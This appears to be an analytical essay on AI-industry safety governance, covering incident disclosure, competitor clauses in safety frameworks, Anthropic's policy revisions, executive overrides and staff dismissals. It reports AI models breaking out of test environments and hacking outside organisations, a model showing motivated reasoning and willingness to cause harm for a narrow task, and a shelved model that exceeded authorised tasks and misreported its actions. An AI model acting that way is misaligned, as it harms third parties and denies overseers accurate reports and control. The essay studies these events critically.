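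The essay also argues, more cynically, that companies will tend to publish the failures that make their models look impressive and hide the ones that make their staff look careless, because an account of a model breaking out of its test environment also advertises the model's ability. OpenAI's disclosure fits this argument, since its models had found a previously unknown flaw, and so does Google's silence about guessed passwords. Anthropic's disclosure fits less well, because its models had exploited weak passwords and a mistake in the test setup.

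A prompt disclosure can also be wrong about the cause. On 30 July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it added two alignment problems to its explanation: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Without that follow-up, the public would have had only the first, more reassuring explanation.

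Google's delay did bring it some bad publicity. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said in its headline that Google had "kept it quiet for months", a charge that OpenAI and Anthropic had avoided. But a bad headline does little harm to a company of Google's size, and this one appeared only because the Journal found out, so the prospect of similar coverage would not deter a developer that expects to keep its secret.

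In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure requirements for tests of frontier models, and for standards for running and containing them.

### Telling the victims

Developers seem to take their duty to victims more seriously than their duty to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they contacted the organisations their models had broken into, and AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to notify affected users. Google is the clearest case, because it told the victims but not the public.

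Victims need disclosure more than anyone, since they may have no other way of learning about an intrusion. Hugging Face had the staff and tools to catch an intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. In the most serious case, Claude had got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the company could not have complained, sued or even changed its passwords.

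A victim that does find out may still have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that offers its models to defenders, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI in the post that revealed who was responsible. Hugging Face had already gone public by then, so it had not traded its silence for help. But a company that first hears of a break-in from the developer may want the developer's help with repairs, and it may not want its customers to know how easily a machine guessed its password. As of 20 September, Google had not named the three companies that Gemini entered.

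## Do one company's weaker safeguards loosen the promises of the others?

Several AI developers have reserved the right in their safety frameworks to relax their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. Under these provisions, called *competitor clauses*, one norm-breaker could release other companies from their promises without any of them breaking a rule. But the largest retreat so far, by Anthropic, came before any rival had done what Anthropic feared.

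### What the clauses allow

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, examined the thirteen frameworks that twelve companies and the Shanghai AI Lab had published by October 2025. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), they report that at least six contain this kind of reasoning: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

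Competitor clauses rely on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious biological attack is 1%, and a new model without safeguards would raise it to 3%. The model's marginal risk is two percentage points. If a rival has already released a similar model and raised the chance to 3%, the new model might raise it only to 3.2%. Its marginal risk is then 0.2 points, although the total risk is higher.

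| Developer and version | What depends on rivals | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether it must delay an extremely capable model until it can argue strongly that the model is safe | It must delay if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards that it can't yet match |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires in one area of danger, such as hacking | It must confirm the rival's lapse, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise overall risk |
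| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | How well it protects a model's weights from theft | Public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critically dangerous at all | The catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model" |

OpenAI may soon change its clause. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new framework was on the way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still assessed the company's newest model under the existing framework.

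OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions, though Fortune (2025) reported that it drew immediate criticism. But the *Preparedness Framework* also lets rivals influence OpenAI's safeguards outside that clause. Whenever the company's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. The framework does not apply the clause's conditions to this ordinary review, so OpenAI could in principle accept weaker safeguards without announcing that a rival was the reason.

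If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, Meta's rule, read literally, could put neither over the critical threshold. Neither model would be essential to a catastrophe, because the other might be enough to enable one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

Google DeepMind's clause on theft is easier to defend. If a thief can download an equally capable model for free, guarding another copy at great expense does little good. In an earlier version, Google went further and said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google removed that line in September 2025 but still says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them.

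### Three hard judgments

To use a competitor clause honestly, a developer has to know whether its rival's model is as capable as its own, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether loosening its own safeguards would raise total risk. The frameworks do not explain how a developer would find out.

Developers find it hard to measure even their own models' abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To judge a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on what the rival publishes, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. If a company overstates its model's abilities in order to win customers, it could accidentally give competitors an excuse to drop their safeguards.

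Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret, and a rival can't detect all of them from the model's behavior. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. When a developer publishes no system card, as xAI at first did with Grok 4, its rivals may mistake its silence for a lack of safeguards.

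How much a second unguarded model adds to total risk depends on the danger. It adds nothing to the risk of a terrorist attack only if the terrorists know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. GovAI's researchers doubt all three conditions, especially the last, because two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

Harm from accidents grows with the number of users. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and its unguarded model seriously harms one in a million, or ten people. If a company with 200 million users copies the rival's standards, the number of people harmed rises from 10 to 210, even though the risk per user is the same for both models. OpenAI's clause wouldn't apply to harms such as bad medical advice, since it covers only biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. But self-improvement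 raises a similar problem. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is about 2%, and it could be higher if the models help each other.

If a developer answers each of the three questions correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all three right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes will probably also favour loosening, because a company under pressure to ship has reasons to overestimate its rival's model and underestimate its rival's safeguards.

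### Sudden and gradual erosion

If one defector led many companies to use their competitor clauses at once, standards could fall suddenly. In Granovetter's riot example, a developer with such a clause would have a threshold of one, meaning it can lower its standards once one other company has.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival only slightly limits how far it could loosen its own safeguards. Suppose five developers' safeguards each score 80 out of 100, and a sixth developer releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 30. If all five have OpenAI's clause and decide that loosening would add little risk, each could lower its score to 31, and the least responsible company would effectively set the standard for the whole industry.

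Standards can also fall gradually, without any obvious defector. Suppose a company loosens its safeguards enough to raise total risk by 5%, an increase it considers too small to matter. Another company takes the new level of risk as its baseline and does the same. After ten such steps, total risk is about 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), though each company could truthfully say it had added only 5%.

A fixed baseline would catch this. If companies had agreed never to let total risk rise more than 10% above its 2023 level, a second 5% increase would break the rule, because the two increases compound to 10.25%. Such a rule would be hard to apply, since nobody can measure the total risk from AI to within a few percent. But companies could at least stop using one another's latest lapse as the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that comparisons based on marginal risk could lead to "risk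 creep".

Gradual erosion seems the greater danger to me, because a sudden drop would attract attention from journalists, customers and governments. Removing a safeguard may also expose a company to legal liability, since a company that had recognised a danger and guarded against it would find it hard to tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that its own negligence made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

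### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

| Date | Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards it had called for |
|---|---|---|
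| September 2023 | 1.0 | In an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | If a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Unless it had a clear lead or its close rivals all had strong safeguards |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | As in version 3.0 |

The emergency in the first version was extreme, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic could help prevent by using AI. The 2024 version replaced it with a situation that could arise in ordinary competition. Anthropic said that in that situation it would acknowledge the overall risk, including its own contribution, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically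 dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Some changes were unrelated to rivals. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees were capable of stealing the model and that the dangers mostly came from elsewhere. This reasoning may be right, but the change shows that a company can loosen its policy shortly before a deadline without relying on a competitor clause.

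*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic previously began with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals didn't match them. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker ones and promises to do more if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to require itself, at a certain level of capability, to have security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model. That level of security is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

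Anthropic kept its existing protections. It also promised to publish a report on its overall risks every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report.

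Four smaller revisions had followed by July. Anthropic (2026) said that the first, version 3.1 on 2 April, made clear that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. But any developer has that freedom, and it does not commit the company to pausing.

### "Has not yet arisen"

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. When it introduced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

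Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. July's version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), repeats these words. So Anthropic replaced the promise because it expected its old competitor clause to become necessary. It did not use the clause itself, which would have required a rival to be at or near a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. This fits Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm only while they expect enough others to follow it. A developer that expects norm-breakers may abandon a burdensome promise before any appear.

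Anthropic's argument depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier. That may be true, but any developer could make the same claim about itself, and outsiders can't easily test it. The argument also depends on rivals behaving the same way whatever Anthropic does. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had paused, it would have credibly signalled danger and might have pushed governments and other companies to act.

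Critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Mowshowitz thought it was better for Anthropic to admit that it would not keep its promises than to break them quietly later, but argued that people had relied on those promises and that future cooperation between companies and governments would be harder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also said that Anthropic should be held to account for breaking its word, and that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

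Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how promising the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026. He argued that the new commitments still had some force because they gave outsiders much more verifiable information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he had never trusted the old policy.

One good argument for the change does not depend on rivals. If a test result would force a company to pause, the company has a reason not to find that result. Removing the automatic pause makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to see it more positively, partly because it encourages this honesty. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of spending on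 safety.

I agree that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one that a company will not keep. But the change still hurts everyone else, because a rival deciding whether to hold back could once point to Anthropic's pledge to do the same, and now has less reason to expect others to join it.

GovAI's researchers worried that others would copy Anthropic's weaker commitments without its added transparency. OpenAI's conduct in the following months does not fit that fear very well. When Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking, OpenAI said the model required stronger safeguards, and Constantin put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's retreat did little harm, because OpenAI had just suffered the Hugging Face incident and had its own reasons to be careful.

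### Promises that go up as well as down

A conditional promise can raise standards if it requires companies to match their most careful rival. Suppose three developers' safeguards score 60, 70 and 80. They should all reach 80 if each must match the strongest, but could all end up at 60 if each may drop to the level of the weakest.

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, on commitments related to competitors, contains three promises of the upward kind:

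- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can.
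- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The third promise also covers less capable models, so it could raise standards sooner.

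A single norm-breaker at the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from its first two promises, both of which are to delay. Suppose Anthropic and four careful rivals all have such models, and then a reckless company builds one. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't alone in front, and the second doesn't apply because not every competitor is careful. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

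Even without a norm-breaker, the second promise requires a lot of evidence. If Anthropic has five close rivals, and each has an independent 90% chance of convincing it that their safeguards are strong, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Two companies with the same promise might also wait for each other to go first. Such promises would take effect more easily if companies published more evidence about their safeguards, which gives careful companies a reason to want outside auditors.

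### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, the leaders of the biggest companies came closer to promising restraint together. On the 12th, days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, he wrote (quoted in Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon wrote that they agreed that the pace should slow. All this took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

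The episode is decent evidence that one company's restraint can encourage others to declare their own, just as weaker safeguards at one company can loosen the promises of others. But agreeing in a social media post is easier than delaying a product. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Within four days, the headline of ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split over the idea of a coordinated slowdown.

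Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models ten days after the essay. The launches show how hard it is for outsiders or rivals to tell a slowdown from business as usual. They don't show that the leaders were insincere, because the companies must have done most of the work on those models before the essay appeared. Six companies did take up one of Amodei's requests within the month by signing the White House accord on independent audits.

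On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking AI past each agreed threshold. The proposal did not set the first threshold or explain how to pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI also said that it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this had hurt its competitive position. If so, OpenAI held back without waiting for its rivals, which Anthropic's policy no longer commits Anthropic to do. OpenAI argued that a company acting alone can lose ground to competitors, and shared thresholds would reduce that disadvantage if everyone kept to them.

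### Punishing a broken promise

The criticism of version 3.0 was itself a sanction, because it made some people trust Anthropic less. Mowshowitz argued that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when it has a strong reason, and observed that almost all mainstream coverage described the change as a retreat from Anthropic's core safety promises. But the criticism was not enough to make Anthropic restore the promise in any of its revisions up to July.

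Dropping the promise probably also weakened later sanctions. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have risked public scrutiny and perhaps regulation by releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund expect a milder reaction if the company instead admits in a published report that the risk is unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead.

Criticising a company for breaking a promise can also discourage others from making one. Anthropic attracted criticism partly because it had made an unusually clear promise to pause and then openly withdrawn it. A company that had never made such a promise could not face the same charge, so an executive at a rival firm might conclude that it is safer to promise nothing. Critics could reduce this risk by judging every developer against the same standard, including those that have made no promises.

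## Can a chief executive override a company's own safety rules?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a chief executive usually doesn't have to break a rule to release a model against the advice of safety staff, because the companies' rules give the chief executive the final decision or a share in it. Safety staff test the model and make recommendations, and directors can step in if they learn of a problem in time.

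### From the test results to the release

In this table, "executive's choice" marks a step that protects the public only if the chief executive respects it.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model? | Staff, in the time the launch date allows (executive's choice) | Staff, in the time the launch date allows (executive's choice) |
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel (executive's choice) | Staff experts, who draft a risk report and collect comments on it (executive's choice) |
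| Who decides? | The chief executive or a deputy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | The board |
| Who can dismiss the advisers? | Management (executive's choice) | Management (executive's choice) |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The board | The board |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out the company's safety policy, approves relevant releases and rules on what the policy means. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after deciding, unless their case relies heavily on the risks that rivals pose. The officer could refuse to agree, but nothing in the policy stops the chief executive from appointing a new officer who would.

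Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and gives the board a summary of the reports every quarter. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy doesn't require this for complaints about the chief executive, who has more power to suppress them.

OpenAI's directors have more formal power. The company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can order further safeguards or halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this power in October 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. They also required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions.

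The committee's weakness is that it depends on the people it oversees. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, the committee's members are part-time and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. In September 2026 its chair, Zico Kolter, was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to add a second such member.

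Google DeepMind's framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies. The February 2025 version named the company's AGI Safety Council as one example, but did not explain what would happen if the council and the chief executive disagreed. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to put particular employees in charge of particular risks, and did not create a separate body to review releases. An outsider can't tell from either framework who could stop a chief executive from overriding it.

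### Reading a rule narrowly

Executives can also keep a rule and decide that it doesn't apply. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics concluded that the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the question before the model went on sale.

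Google faced a similar dispute that month over an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google first said that its tests of the older model covered the update, and then that it had run additional tests. The second answer may well be true, but users could not check it because Google did not publish those tests.

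Even honest people can face pressure to interpret results favourably. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account is useful because he was defending the company's decision to drop its promise to pause, and could have blamed competitors alone.

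### The joint safety board

OpenAI's early record shows how a review can fail when executives don't tell the reviewers what is happening. In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine powerful models before their first release, although no law required them to.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam Online, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the test, then confirmed it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

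This breach was Microsoft's, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overrode a rule. The complaint about Altman concerned what he told his board. Tasha McCauley, a director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Whether he was hiding anything is disputed. Madhyamam Online reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test at the time, and Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

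In sworn testimony shown in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

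If Murati is right, Altman tried to avoid a review by persuading a colleague that someone else had approved an exception. He would not have had to abolish the review or openly refuse to take part. A written exemption, signed by the lawyers and copied to the directors, would have made such a claim easy to check.

Murati's testimony is one person's account of a conversation. She gave it in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, the founder of OpenAI's competitor xAI, who accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit origins. The jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not settle whether Altman misled Murati, because that claim was not before the jury.

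### Five days without Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had compiled about seventy pages of messages and documents for other directors. In his memos, he accused Altman of misrepresenting facts and deceiving people about internal safety procedures. Another director, Helen Toner, later testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

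The board could dismiss Altman without anyone's permission, but it could not make the decision last. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Sutskever changed sides. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

People still disagree about whether the dismissal was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The former directors have described secrecy and resistance to oversight, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the warning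 signs that led them to act. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if their distrust started with something else.

The staff's letter is also ambiguous. The board had given employees little explanation, and many of them may have sincerely thought it had acted badly. They also had money at stake, since investors were preparing to buy their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. When a chief executive's departure would cost employees a fortune, they have a financial reason to oppose it, which gives the executive a protection against removal that no safety framework mentions.

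The precedent is discouraging for the next director who considers dismissing a chief executive. A board that wants its decision to stand would need evidence it can show the staff, a successor the staff would accept, and enough money to outlast an investor's objections. The 2023 board lacked at least the evidence, or chose not to use it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

Six months later, OpenAI tested GPT-4o, its next major model, for catastrophic risks in a single week. This was the first big test of the company's new Preparedness Framework. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some safety staff felt pressured to finish in time for a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said in the report, which the Sun Journal reprinted.

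OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team said the week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and lined up human evaluators in several cities. Company leaders had also agreed in April to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming.

Both sides agree that the tests took a week, but they disagree about whether the tests were good enough. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. The fallback plan is a point in OpenAI's favour, because a bad result would not have forced the company to cancel the launch. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results, which made the advisers less likely to find a reason to object.

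Altman and his colleagues didn't have to override the framework to rush the tests, because it set no minimum testing period. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing suggests that the rushed tests missed a catastrophic danger. The same procedure would be much riskier with a more capable model. If the framework set a minimum period that only directors could shorten, an executive in a hurry would at least have to ask their permission.

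### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that the researchers might have shared some sensitive information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October, they published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership and safety oversight groups.

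OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its "near-term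 interests".

Outsiders can't judge which account is right without seeing the messages and the policy. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer. A developer also has good reasons to control what information is shared outside the company, including details of security flaws that an attacker could use.

On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already asked OpenAI why it gave METR and Redwood Research data from only a limited period, and whether it had refused them anything they requested. The letter cites a public post by Korbak. This does not establish why OpenAI dismissed him, but it makes the company's silence about the details more damaging to its credibility.

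The dismissals matter for outside testing whatever the reason for them. Employees who work with evaluators often have to decide whether to answer a question that nobody anticipated. The company may dismiss them if they share too much, whereas METR may never notice an omission. After seeing three colleagues lose their jobs, a sensible employee will withhold even some information that the policy allows them to share.

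Small teams are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose a company is hiding a serious problem, and each employee who knows about it has an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one speaks up is 87%, and if fear halves each person's chance, that falls only to 63%. If just ten people know, the same fear cuts the chance that anyone speaks up from 10% to 5%. Real employees influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but they illustrate why it helps that Anthropic shows its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff. Until July 2026, it had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance.

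Companies could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance with evaluators on what staff may share, and by naming someone who can approve unexpected requests quickly. Giving evaluators their own access to company systems, as Anthropic has begun to do with METR, would help more, because evaluators would depend less on the courage of individual employees. The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

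### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Days before news of the dismissals, OpenAI had given the best recent example of a company holding back a model because of its own tests. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

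*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within the tasks users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two failures are worse in combination, because a user can correct a model that goes too far if it reports its actions accurately, but may never find out if it doesn't.

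OpenAI gave up a flagship product weeks before its launch, which was a bigger sacrifice than publishing a framework or signing a pledge. The decision is good evidence that safety tests can change what OpenAI sells, but weaker evidence that they can constrain Altman. There is no public evidence that he wanted to release the model, or that the Safety and Security Committee had to order him not to. OpenAI might have followed the rule because the safety team won an argument, or because everyone agreed.

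OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier, and customers would have quickly abandoned a product that exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it had done. A better test of the rules would be a model that customers love but that fails a safety evaluation for a danger they will never notice.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The public has no guarantee that OpenAI will judge as well next time. Shelving a release also leaves the model on the company's own computers. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so a decision about public release couldn't have prevented it.

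### Who has actually stopped anything?

| Check | Decisions it is known to have stopped or reversed | What else it has done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Formally asked for two model releases to be delayed | Caused other delays by asking for information |
| OpenAI's 2023 board | Removed Altman for five days | Made its distrust of him public |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Gained the right to request outside reviews |
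| Staff acting together | Helped reverse Altman's removal | Publicised calls for a slowdown |
| Individual resignations | None | Publicised concerns about safety |
| Whistleblowers and open letters | None | Publicised restrictions on what staff could say |
| Investors | Helped reverse Altman's removal | Pressed for weaker nonprofit control |

Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial is the strongest evidence that independent directors can slow a release. He said OpenAI's committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its questions had delayed models many other times. He also said management had not pushed back, so the committee's power has not been tested against a chief executive who refuses a delay. Kolter didn't say which models were delayed, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays lasted days or months.

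The committee's role in the Hugging Face incident is unknown. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, three days after the agents crashed an internal server, and has not said whether anyone consulted the committee first. The signatories of the White House accord have promised board committees of their own, which will face the same difficulty if executives decide what information the committees receive.

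Anthropic's Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors, which gives it considerable power over the long run but less over any single release. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewer. But it has no general veto over releases, and the board only has to consult it before changing the safety policy. Anthropic also designed the Trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust may have influenced decisions privately, but there is no public case in which it stopped one.

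Resignations have been better at attracting attention than at changing decisions. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the risks of very advanced AI, left days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI later distributed the team's work among other groups. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes more researchers leaving OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. Someone who resigns can warn the public once, but can no longer object to the next release from inside the company.

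Some departures give the public no warning. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left his role as head of OpenAI's preparedness team weeks before the public learned of it from his LinkedIn page, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism.

A resignation may have more influence when colleagues support it, because a company can replace one researcher far more easily than a thousand. When an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 and said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", a senior colleague publicly agreed, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Within days, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. The resignation may have affected the timing of his call, but 1,224 employees of leading developers had already signed a letter that July asking for the option to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it,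 as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

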